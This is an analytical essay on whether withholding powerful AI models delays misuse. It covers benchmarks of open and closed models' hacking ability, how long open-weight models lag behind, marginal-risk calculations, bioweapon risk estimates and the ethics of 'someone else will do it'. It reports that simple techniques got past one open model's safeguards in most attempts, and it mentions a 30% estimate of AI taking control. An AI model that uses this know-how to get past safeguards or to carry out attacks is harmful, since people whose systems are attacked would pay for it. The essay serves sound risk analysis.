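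Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a more elaborate system. The model first divided a file into sections, then separate copies each examined one section. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts with this system, while GPT-5.4 never found it. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and a third flaw, in a cryptography library, every time. Both had only partial success on two other cases. Vidoc spent less than $30 per file and did not try to build a working attack.

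| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE | The relevant function and some context | 8 of 8 models recognised it | Grades from A+ to F |
| Semgrep | The whole file | No model fully identified it | No model fully identified it |
| Vidoc | The whole file, which the model divided up itself | Both models, 3 of 3 attempts | Opus 4.6 in 3 of 3, GPT-5.4 in 0 of 3 |

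The comparison between Semgrep and Vidoc supports Fort more than his own test does. Opus 4.6 failed on the OpenBSD file in one company's system and succeeded in the other's, so the system seems to have made the difference. But the companies used different prompts and few attempts, and both sell security products, so the evidence is only suggestive. The models that succeeded for Vidoc were also closed, so their developers can monitor an attacker and cut off access.

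Both companies still told the models which file to examine. Fort notes that large codebases often have hundreds of thousands of files. At Vidoc's upper limit of $30 per file, checking 100,000 files would cost $3 million. An attacker could reduce the cost by ranking the files and checking only the most promising, but would also have to sort through false alarms.

In Semgrep's later benchmark, *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, an open-weight model costing $4.29 a run did better than Mythos at finding one common type of flaw. Semgrep had configured Mythos to look for many types and graded it by a different method, so the result shows that a weaker model can do better on a narrow task, but it is only weak evidence about overall ability.

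An attacker also has to turn a flaw into a working attack, and Mythos had a much clearer lead at this. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure that skill, and placed Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the previous trend. It found much weaker evidence of a jump in finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos. Building a better system around a weaker model could therefore give defenders much of what they need, since they mostly have to find and repair flaws. None of these tests showed that such a system would also let an attacker turn flaws into working attacks.

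### Waiting for someone else to publish

The cheapest way to get a comparable model is to wait for another developer to release one. Waiting requires no model training and little skill, and the only large expense is the hardware to run the model. Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, according to Axios, but by mid-September it was available as an open-weight model, including to actors who could never have trained one themselves. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in between 64% and 100% of their simulated attempts.

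Someone who waits for an open-weight model to catch up with a withheld one cannot choose when that happens. Epoch AI puts the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026, but the gap depends on what a few companies decide to publish. Meta argued for open models in 2024 and later moved away from them, while the Chinese company Baidu moved towards them after DeepSeek's success. The original developer may also hasten an open release by withholding its model. Cottier found that EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience published their models partly in reaction to restrictions on GPT-3 and similar models. This fits Clark's suspicion that withholding GPT-2 encouraged people to copy it.

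### Who counts as a determined actor?

People who misuse AI have mostly used whatever was already available. The hackers in Anthropic's September report included a suspected Russian espionage group, extortion gangs and a lone activist, and all of them used public Claude models. Anthropic can only see people who use its service, so the report can't be used to estimate how many others built their own models. Even a state-backed group may prefer an American company's public model while it can get one, but it might try harder to get the ability it wanted if no public model offered it.

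States and well-funded companies are therefore the main "determined actors" in the full sense of premise 2, meaning those who can obtain an equivalent model by their own efforts. Criminal groups can be just as determined, but they depend much more on what others publish. The entries below are judgements based on the cases above, since nobody has measured most of them directly.

| Actor | Training | Distillation | Theft of weights | Better system, weaker model | Waiting |
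|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Yes, with enough chips and engineers | Yes, through a capable laboratory | The most able of the four | Yes | Yes, but may not need to |
| Well-funded company | Yes, especially for one narrow ability | Yes, and Anthropic alleges that seven Chinese laboratories tried | Possible, at great legal risk | Yes | Yes |
| Criminal group | Unlikely, because of the cost | Unlikely to match a leading model | Difficult, and stolen accounts are easier | Yes for finding flaws, if it has experts | Yes, if it can get the hardware |
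| Lone novice | No | No | No | Only with ready-made tools | Yes, if someone else runs the model |

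## How long does it take for an equivalent model to become freely available?

People who can't train a model themselves can still wait for someone to publish one. This wait is called the lag, the time from when a capability first appears in a closed model to when it appears in an open-weight model. For these people, premise 3 of the replication argument, that determined actors will replicate the model soon, holds only if the lag is short. Most estimates from 2026 are between four and ten months. They differ partly because researchers tested different abilities and partly because they measured the lag differently.

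### Measuring a lag

To measure a lag, researchers test an open-weight model and note its score. They then find the first closed model that reached the same score and count the months between the two releases. For a score *s*:

lag(*s*) = date an open-weight model first reached *s* − date a closed model first reached *s*

An open model's lag behind the frontier can depend on the test. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released on 16 June. On 70 short hacking tasks, the model did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out on 5 February. That is a lag of 131 days, or 4.3 months, the figure that Import AI (2026) gives. On a long simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, which is a lag of 204 days, or 6.7 months.

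Each of these figures measures a gap that has already closed. The 4.3-month figure is how long the abilities of February 2026 models took to become downloadable. A developer deciding whether to release a new model wants to know how long that model's abilities will take, which nobody can measure until an open model catches up. If closed models suddenly jump ahead, the measured lag can stay short for months because it excludes the new gap until that gap closes.

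The measured lag also depends slightly on which release date is used, because Chinese developers have begun to offer models as a hosted service before publishing the weights. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but released the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with security partners. The lag is half a month shorter if measured to the announcement rather than to the day anyone could download the model.

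### General ability

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, repeated the comparison in May and found an average gap of four months and 8 points since January.

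OpenAI took more than eight months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, a gain of about eight points. Points don't convert into months at a fixed rate, because closed models improve in jumps and several companies take turns in the lead.

Another 2026 analysis, of 17 benchmarks and about 110 data points, found longer lags. The researchers set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and recorded when a closed model and then an open one first crossed each threshold. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same thresholds 4.3 months later. The recent lag was roughly 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones, whose questions the testers keep secret.

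Most of the scores came from Epoch AI's own collection, so the choice of tests and the way of counting probably explain much of the difference from Epoch AI's four-month figure. A more worrying explanation for the contrast between public and private tests is that a developer can train on a public test's questions, deliberately or by accident, or keep adjusting a model until its score rises. If developers of open models do this more than their closed rivals, public tests make open models look better than they are. The researchers suspected this, and guessed that the lag on real work is even longer than the lag on private tests.

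But some of the contrast may come from three problems with the testing, all of which would make the lag on private tests look too long. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies that promise not to keep data, and these companies sometimes run a model slightly less well than its developer would. Some private tests are also only partly private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, which could have let its models reach a given score early. Finally, testers usually try more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky result.

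On both the public and private tests, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag also rose, from three months to four, but a one-month change is only weak evidence of a trend.

### Hacking ability

AISI found the opposite trend for hacking. It estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

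The 70 short tasks behind this estimate cover skills such as finding flaws, breaking into websites and working out what a program does without its source code. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could typically solve 18 of them, 8 require a specialist with more than ten years' experience, and the rest fall in between. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at every level of difficulty.

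The long test was a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. It may have lacked the skill for the next step or been unable to carry out such a long plan. AISI has far fewer ranges than short tasks, so it treats the ranges as weaker evidence.

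AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months also fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model in the comparison. V4-Pro was about five months behind on the short tasks but more than seven months behind on the range. There it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for hacking.

Other testers got similar results for models from early 2026. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about equal to Opus 4.6 at hacking, which implies a lag of about four months. It judged GLM-5.2 about equal only to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in general ability, which implies a lag of about six months. 4o4 AI found that the best closed models succeeded half the time on tasks that take a human expert 3.2 hours, and that the open-weight GLM-5 trailed the closed models by 5.7 months on this measure.

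All of these comparisons use closed models that came out before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict how soon open models would match those two models.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July, gave an early indication of how long this takes. The Decoder reported that it never gained the highest level of control on ExploitBench and got about halfway through The Last Ones on average. Its overall ExploitBench score was 32%, compared with an average of 76% for the leading American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed all of The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts. The first model to do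 that was Mythos Preview, barely three months earlier.

Kimi K3 was thus about three months behind the closed models if the standard is completing a single attack, but it had not caught up at all if the standard is taking full control of the target program. Its low average scores are compatible with a short lag because the closed models had just improved so much. Results were also mixed in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular. Kimi K3 did clearly better than GLM-5.2, which had solved none of the challenges in one set, but Kimi K3 had no confirmed successes on a harder set.

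In October Epoch AI applied its own method to hacking and concluded that GLM-5.3, by then the best open-weight model on its cyber index, scored as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). GLM-5.3 was announced in August, so by this estimate it matched the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview.

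AISI's latest comparison, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), is the best evidence on what happened after the April jump. It compares Moonshot's October model with Anthropic's June model, which AISI takes to represent the best closed models of that month. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5, but Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes three new ranges that AISI used, all with better security than The Last Ones. In "Doing Life", a 23-step attack on a small company, every machine runs antivirus software and the model starts inside the network. In the advanced version, the model starts outside the network with no passwords and only one vulnerable website to attack. "Zero Energy" has no planted route, and a security review had found no known way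 in.

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10 attempts, step 20 on average | 2 of 10 attempts, step 19 on average |
| Doing Life, advanced | 1 of 10 attempts | 0 of 10 attempts, step 21 at best |
| Zero Energy | 0 of 12 attempts | 0 of 12 attempts |

A result of 3 against 2 doesn't show which model is better, because a model that succeeds 30% of the time in the long run will succeed at most twice in ten attempts about 38% of the time. The test also can't rule out a modest difference. The two models are therefore comparable at attacking these networks, but they may not be comparable at everything that led Anthropic to restrict its own. AISI did not test how well the models write exploits, the programs that take advantage of a flaw, and Moonshot had deliberately reduced that ability in its model before release.

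Faisal counted about four and a half months between Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI concluded that the lag had "broadly held". The jump in April had not given defenders more time, at least on this kind of test, and the abilities that became public after that wait were much more dangerous than those of a year earlier.

A new gap between closed and open-weight models has already opened. A week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects abilities like those of today's best closed models to reach open-weight models in 2027.

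### Two clocks

When a developer withholds a model, a rival laboratory may have an equivalent closed model well before the public can download one. After Mythos Preview, OpenAI had a comparable model within 16 days, but it took roughly four to seven months for one to become available to download.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). GPT-5.5 followed on 23 April, according to Epoch AI's release data. A week later, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 did better on a set of shorter exercises (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*). Anthropic moved ahead again in May, when a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which no model had solved before,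 in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

Sixteen days is far too short to train such a model, so OpenAI must have been developing GPT-5.5 well before Anthropic's announcement. The two laboratories were already close, so the interval is little evidence of how fast one could copy the other. It also shows that developers have difficulty estimating their lead. Graham, whose team had tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic, had expected other companies to need six to eighteen months.

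For a developer worried about uncontrolled misuse, the date of the first open equivalent matters more than the date of the first closed one, because OpenAI can still monitor and block people who misuse GPT-5.5. The date of the first open equivalent depends on what counts as equivalent.

| Standard | First open-weight model known to meet it | Weights available | Time since Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
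| Completes The Last Ones at least once | Kimi K3 | Late July, as planned by Moonshot | Under 4 months |
| Builds complete exploits on its own | GLM-5.3 | Late August | Under 5 months |
| Performs like Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | November | About 7 months |

Kimi K3 is equivalent to Mythos Preview only by a low standard. It completed the range less often, and it is weak at writing exploits, the skill that largely led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview.

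There is a stronger case that GLM-5.3 is equivalent to Mythos Preview. In September Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with abilities similar to those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They work for Anthropic, which had predicted this, but Epoch AI later found practical evidence of the same skill. Software developers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. However, Epoch AI's index still placed GLM-5.3 behind Mythos Preview overall.

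Kimi K3.1 Pro meets the strictest of the three standards, since Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as a modest improvement on Mythos Preview. Late August is therefore a reasonable date for the ability to write exploits, and November for the ability to attack whole networks. The true date for network attacks may be earlier than November, because AISI has not published a comparison between GLM-5.3 and the Mythos models on these ranges.

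### Errors and omissions

The lag is probably shorter than it looks because of how testers run open models. AISI did not adjust its set-up to get the best out of them and thinks it slightly underestimated their ability in July. Attackers can take as long as they like to make such adjustments. They can also retrain an open model or build a better system around it, so its abilities may keep growing after researchers stop measuring the lag.

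Unreleased models, by contrast, can make the measured gap too small. A laboratory may use a model internally for months before announcing it, and the count starts only when outsiders learn what the model can do. Epoch AI has acknowledged that the true gap may be larger for this reason, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *What Epoch AI's 4-Month Capability Gap Means*. If a laboratory has already kept a model private for three months and the lag from announcement is four, its total lead over the open models is seven months, but its decision at the announcement affects only the remaining four.

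No people defended the networks in AISI's ranges, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI said that success on the two Doing Life ranges does not necessarily mean that a model could break into a well-defended network. This seriously limits what we can conclude about danger from these tests. It is less of a problem for estimating the lag between closed and open models, because both attacked the same networks, although the lag could be different if stealth mattered.

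People who can download a model may not have the hardware to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes its successor as about the same size. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights would fill 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters and would fill only four, so far more people could run it privately.

An attacker who cannot afford the chips can pay a company that hosts the model. AISI did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro at a cost of about $42 per successful attack, and the model refused none of the tasks. A hosting company could still notice an attacker and cut off access, so the cost of hardware preserves some control for a limited time after the weights are public. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less.

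There are few measures of specific abilities other than hacking. In one Epoch AI test, models answer questions about photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture, and open models trail by about seven months. This result is some evidence about visual reasoning, but not about misuse.

No published measure of the lag appears to exist for biology, where developers fear that a model could help someone make a weapon. AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results. A program can check within seconds whether an attack on software worked, which makes it easy to train a model by trial and error. Nobody can check a laboratory procedure that way, so open models might take longer to catch up in biology. But much of the relevant knowledge is in published papers that any developer can train on, which might shorten the lag.

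## How much harm does a release add if others will catch up anyway?

If an equivalent open-weight model is only months away, a developer that publishes its own model now adds only part of the harm that people will eventually do with such models. That part is the marginal risk of the release, and premise 4 of the replication argument is that this risk is small. A short wait doesn't guarantee that, because the risk also depends on who would otherwise have to wait and how much harm they would do with the released model in the meantime.

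### Marginal risk

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues set out a framework for assessing marginal risk. They thought researchers disagreed about the dangers of open models partly because they were answering different questions. For example, an open model can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but so can the internet. A researcher who looks only at the model's answers will find a danger that one who compares them with a web search may not.

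The framework has six steps. Researchers first name the threat and who might carry it out, then describe the existing risk and defences. Next, they look for evidence of any risk that open models add, assess how easily defenders could respond, and state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete.

In their two examples, they judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because someone with no expertise can make such images with a fine-tuned model, many image models run on a phone, and plausible defences seem hard to find.

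The first of these judgements has not held up well. It rested on the assumption that defenders would still have better tools than attackers, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models to automate the search for software flaws. By 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks. Kapoor and colleagues' method is still sound, but an estimate of marginal risk can go out of date within a couple of years.

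The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took the same approach in its 2024 report to the president on open weights. It counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from comparable closed models, greater than the risk from other technologies such as search engines, and additional to the risk from weights that were already public. Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology had urged the agency to focus on marginal risk.

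NTIA also noted that researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model may arrive only after its weights are public. Researchers also need to agree on what to compare a model with, and Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that these shared baselines are often difficult to establish. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (November 2026) found in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most evaluations still did not compare models systematically with existing alternatives. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models.

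### A simple calculation

A simple model helps to show what premise 4 requires. Divide the people who might misuse a model into classes. For each class *i*, let *h*ᵢ be the extra harm per month that one would expect from the whole class once it has the capability. Let *L*ᵢ be the number of months the class would otherwise wait for an equivalent. If *B* stands for the benefits that legitimate users lose during the delay, then:

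net benefit of withholding = sum of (*h*ᵢ × *L*ᵢ) − *B*

The numbers below are invented, and a unit of harm could be anything from a dollar to a death.

| Class | Harm per month (*h*) | Months of waiting (*L*) | Harm averted by withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Criminal groups | 5 | 7 | 35 |
| Novices | 10 | 7 | 70 |
| Total | | | 107 |

States, the most determined actors, account for only 2 of the 107 units. Even if a critic is right that states will have an equivalent within a month, withholding the model would still avert 105 units of harm from everyone else. In this example, premises 2 and 3 are true of the most determined actors, but premise 4 is false.

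A critic could object that states can do far more damage than this. Suppose they cause 100 units of harm a month instead of 2. Over the first year, immediate release would then lead to 1,380 units of harm, and withholding would lead to 1,175. Withholding would avert 205 units, 100 of them from states, but the critic can fairly say that about 85% of the harm would remain.

But this does not support premise 4, which is about the harm that the release adds, and that harm has nearly doubled, from 107 units to 205. If the most determined actors are very dangerous, even one month of delay is valuable. Premise 4 holds only if everyone who would do serious harm would get the capability almost as soon without the release. The critic therefore needs to show that states already have the capability, or will have it within days, and that criminals and novices would do little harm with it.

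The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. If the open-weight equivalent arrives after four months instead of seven, the original total falls from 107 to 62. If it still takes seven months but most novices cannot afford the hardware, so that they cause 1 unit of harm a month instead of 10, the total falls to 44.

The benefits matter just as much. In the original example, withholding the model for seven months is worthwhile only if legitimate users lose less than about 15 units of benefit a month. If giving selected organisations access preserves half of the benefits, and nobody misuses that access, publication would have to be worth more than about 30 units a month to justify the harm. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework provides no way to make this trade-off, so a finding of low marginal risk does not settle whether to publish.

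### Who is waiting

Labels such as "criminal groups" can cover very different attackers. A rich extortion gang may be able to rent chips but not know how to adapt a model, while a few skilled programmers may know how to adapt one but be unable to rent the chips. Zhang argues that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers vague or unstated, and proposes describing each attacker by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. A developer that specified these before testing would at least make clear whose *h* and *L* it was estimating.

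Testing cannot easily establish that *h* is small. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canada's House of Commons in 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Anthropic said that year that, after extensive evaluations, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A developer releasing open weights also has to estimate what an attacker could do with the model after retraining it, so Tse and colleagues recommend testing the worst case as well as the published model.

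The classes also affect one another. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and point out that ordinary users do not have to remove a model's safeguards themselves, because one professional team can remove them and publish the altered copy. Safeguards that would stop a novice working alone therefore do little to reduce *h* for novices as a class.

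The same applies to replication. If a state builds an equivalent after one month and keeps it secret, criminals and novices still wait seven months. If the state publishes it, everyone's wait falls to one month, and the harm averted in the original example falls from 107 units to 17. Premise 2 is about whether determined actors can replicate a model, but for everyone else it matters more whether those actors share it. An intelligence agency has good reason to keep a hacking tool secret, but some companies publish weights to attract users.

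### Harm after the delay

Withholding a model removes some months of exposure, but once an equivalent is available, harm continues at the same rate unless something else has changed. The formula also assumes that harm accumulates steadily, which is plausible for a fraud that criminals can repeat indefinitely but less so if attackers have a fixed stock of weaknesses to exploit, such as old, unpatched machines. A seven-month delay may then only postpone the same damage, unless someone patches the machines in the meantime.

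If defences improve during the delay, the benefit can continue after the delay ends. Suppose defenders use the seven months to reduce the harm criminal groups cause from 5 units a month to 4, and would not have done so otherwise. After three years, the improvement has averted 36 units of harm, slightly more than the 35 averted by keeping the model from those groups for seven months.

Tse and colleagues build this into their proposed threshold for release, which is whether the danger from a model exceeds what society can absorb at the time. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish one year and acceptable the next. They also repeat the argument that open weights help defenders, in which Z.ai has an interest, but they treat a net benefit as dependent on whether defenders adapt faster than open models improve and attackers get hold of them.

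A release can also shorten the wait for the next model, because rivals can study the published weights, distil the model or build on it. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks it is bad to publish a model whose design reveals major advances unknown to the most relevant competitors, but that most AI companies leak so much that this is rarely decisive (Greenblatt 2025, *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*). Suppose the next model is twice as dangerous as the one in the original example, and publishing the current model brings the next one forward by one month for everyone. That adds 34 units of harm, which a comparison between the current model and its existing equivalents would leave out.

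Withholding might also provoke people to copy the model, as Clark suspected it did with GPT-2, and so shorten the wait. If the wait for criminals and novices fell from seven months to five, withholding would avert 77 units of harm instead of 107. That would weaken the case for withholding but not reverse it.

### Rare catastrophes

Monthly averages can be misleading when most of the expected harm comes from an event that will probably never happen. Greenblatt's 2025 estimate for biological weapons is an example. Anthropic had said it could not rule out that its Opus 4 model would significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons, and Greenblatt asked what would happen if models with this ability were available as open weights.

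He estimated that open models would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thought open models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths, so his total requires either an increase closer to 0.3 points or some chance of a much deadlier pandemic. He stressed that the estimate was very uncertain because it depends on how many reasonably competent people would attempt bioterrorism. One well-publicised attack might also inspire others.

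A commenter on Greenblatt's post compared his estimate with historical death rates. At the average rate from 1900 to 2023, epidemics and pandemics would kill about 2.4 million people a year in today's population. Greenblatt's estimate would increase this by about 4%. The comparison makes his estimate look less extreme, but it is not evidence that the estimate is correct.

Greenblatt compared a world that has such open models with one that has none and where closed models have good safeguards, so his figure is not the marginal risk of one company's release. Even if another developer is certain to publish an equivalent model, the first release adds a large number of expected deaths, about 58,000 if the equivalent comes seven months later and about 8,000 if it comes one month later.

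They are also almost impossible to check afterwards. Even if a release raises the yearly chance of a pandemic by 0.3 percentage points, delaying it by seven months would prevent one only about once in 600 times. In nearly every case there would have been no pandemic with or without the delay, and the developer would seem to have withheld its model for no reason. So an uneventful record like GPT-2's is very weak evidence about a model whose main danger is a rare catastrophe.

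Greenblatt estimated the annual damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion, valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million to allow for wider economic losses. He doubted that the ordinary benefits of open weights were that large. To match the damage, they would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% compared with offering the same model only as a service.

He nevertheless thought that publishing such models was probably beneficial overall, because he was more worried that AI systems would later take control from humanity. He put the chance of that at roughly 30%, and thought that perhaps 20% of people would die from this and other AI-related causes. Researchers outside the large companies can use open weights to study AI safety, and capable public models make more people aware of the risks. If expected deaths equal 20% of the world's population, reducing them by about one part in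 16,000 would offset a year of the harm he estimated.

This is also the weakest part of his argument, because an effect that small could easily be in the opposite direction. Greenblatt accepts that open weights help outside researchers make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably harmful, and he does not fully defend his view that the benefits are larger. A reader who expects governments and companies to handle the later dangers well, or who thinks safety researchers could get enough access without public weights, would have much less reason to accept the deaths. Greenblatt agrees that either point would weaken his case.

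Because he is uncertain, he would not campaign for either side. He would not promote releases that impose "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He would not campaign against them either, because he thinks they probably do more good than harm and because a fight with supporters of open models would be politically damaging. He does not think that setting a precedent against later, more dangerous releases is a good enough reason to start that fight.

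Greenblatt would instead press companies to keep their existing safety commitments and be honest about the dangers. He also wants them to remove virology data from training, which he guessed might reduce the risk two- or threefold. And he wants them to lobby for better screening of synthetic DNA orders, which he thought could eliminate most of the risk from models that help amateurs. His view of publication would change once models could speed up AI research substantially, perhaps making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, or could survive and copy themselves without human help.

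### The moving baseline

Under NTIA's third condition, a risk must be additional to that from weights already public. Each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next, so harm can accumulate. Suppose developers may publish any model that adds no more than 10% to the harm that existing open models make possible. After eight releases that each add 10%, the expected harm has more than doubled, though every release followed the rule. OpenAI's comparison of the full GPT-2 with its August version had the same weakness.

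The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of a "boiling frog" scenario, in which small increases in risk compound into a large one even if each seems acceptable. It recommends comparing marginal risk with a fixed level of risk that society is willing to tolerate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats the warning.

When several developers publish models, the least cautious of them can set the baseline for judging how much harm another release adds. That baseline should be the best available model for the particular misuse, because a model can be better overall and still be less useful for making a weapon. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) contrasts Anthropic's warnings about Opus 4 with DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model that scored higher on general benchmarks after an update in May 2025. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that those benchmarks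 do not match Anthropic's tests for dangerous abilities. R1's scores therefore don't show that publishing Opus 4 would add no harm.

Defenders of marginal risk can reply that a fixed baseline ignores what is already available. If anyone can download an equally dangerous model, nobody who can run it has to wait for another. Withholding a new model then prevents almost no harm but still denies legitimate users its benefits. A developer that compared its model with the tools of 2023 might withhold one weaker than those attackers already have. NTIA makes the related policy point that restrictions work best on weights nobody has published yet.

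This reply is right about a single release, but it does not show that the accumulated risk is acceptable. NTIA itself warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one. A developer needs the current baseline to estimate the effect of its own decision. Governments, or developers acting together, need a fixed baseline to decide whether the whole series of releases should continue, because they, unlike a single developer, can lengthen the wait for everyone.

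Tse and colleagues try to combine the two. They recommend lighter checks for open models well below the best closed ones. That alone would allow increasingly dangerous releases as the closed models improved, so they also ask developers to review periodically whether the accumulated increase in capability has changed what is safe to publish. This addresses the problem only if developers are willing to stop when a review finds that further releases would be unsafe, even though their latest model may add little by itself.

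### Is "someone else will do it" an excuse?

A developer might be wrong to publish a model even if doing so adds little harm. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) imagines a scientist who gives a similar excuse for taking a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did the work, but says someone else will take the job if he refuses.

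Glover judges actions by their consequences, so he accepts that "someone else will do it anyway" could sometimes be a good defence. But he thinks people who use it usually overlook side effects. The scientist could do something more useful instead, and refusing on principle might make such work slightly less respectable among colleagues. These effects can also build on themselves, as when each person who abandons a currency makes others more likely to do so.

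Glover also objects to treating a small share of a large harm as no harm at all. He imagines 100 bandits who each steal a bowl of 100 beans from a different villager. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but they all lose their lunch. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. The moving baseline raises the same problem, since a series of developers can each add a barely noticeable risk and together add a large one.

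If one release is enough to give everyone the capability, however, a second developer that publishes an equivalent model may not add even a share of the harm. Glover's objection would then have to rest on side effects. The first developer has a weaker excuse than the scientist, because it can say only that someone else would have published later, and it is responsible for what happens in between.

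One objection to Glover is that an action can be unfair even if it leaves nobody worse off. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for a Pomona College ethics course, points out that Glover considers unfairness only when it burdens others. If this objection is right, a developer that gains customers by publishing while its rivals hold back may wrong those rivals, even if an equivalent model was about to appear anyway.

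Others think the excuse would justify too much. The philosopher William MacAskill argues that an altruist may do more good in a morally dubious job than the person who would otherwise take it, for example by donating the salary. A critic on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's practical ethics blog objects that this reasoning has no moral limit. Glover notices the same difficulty, since someone else will always be willing to work as a hired killer. He responds by counting every consequence, including the effect on what others do. This will not satisfy someone who thinks certain acts are wrong whatever their consequences, but it means a developer cannot excuse itself merely by pointing to a rival.

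## What can defenders do with the time gained?

Withholding a model postpones misuse, but it does lasting good only if people use the delay to make the model less dangerous. To do that, they must be able to build a defence and get it to the people at risk before others replicate the model. If replication takes six months, a vaccine that takes three years will come too late, and so will a software fix that programmers write in two weeks but users install a year later.

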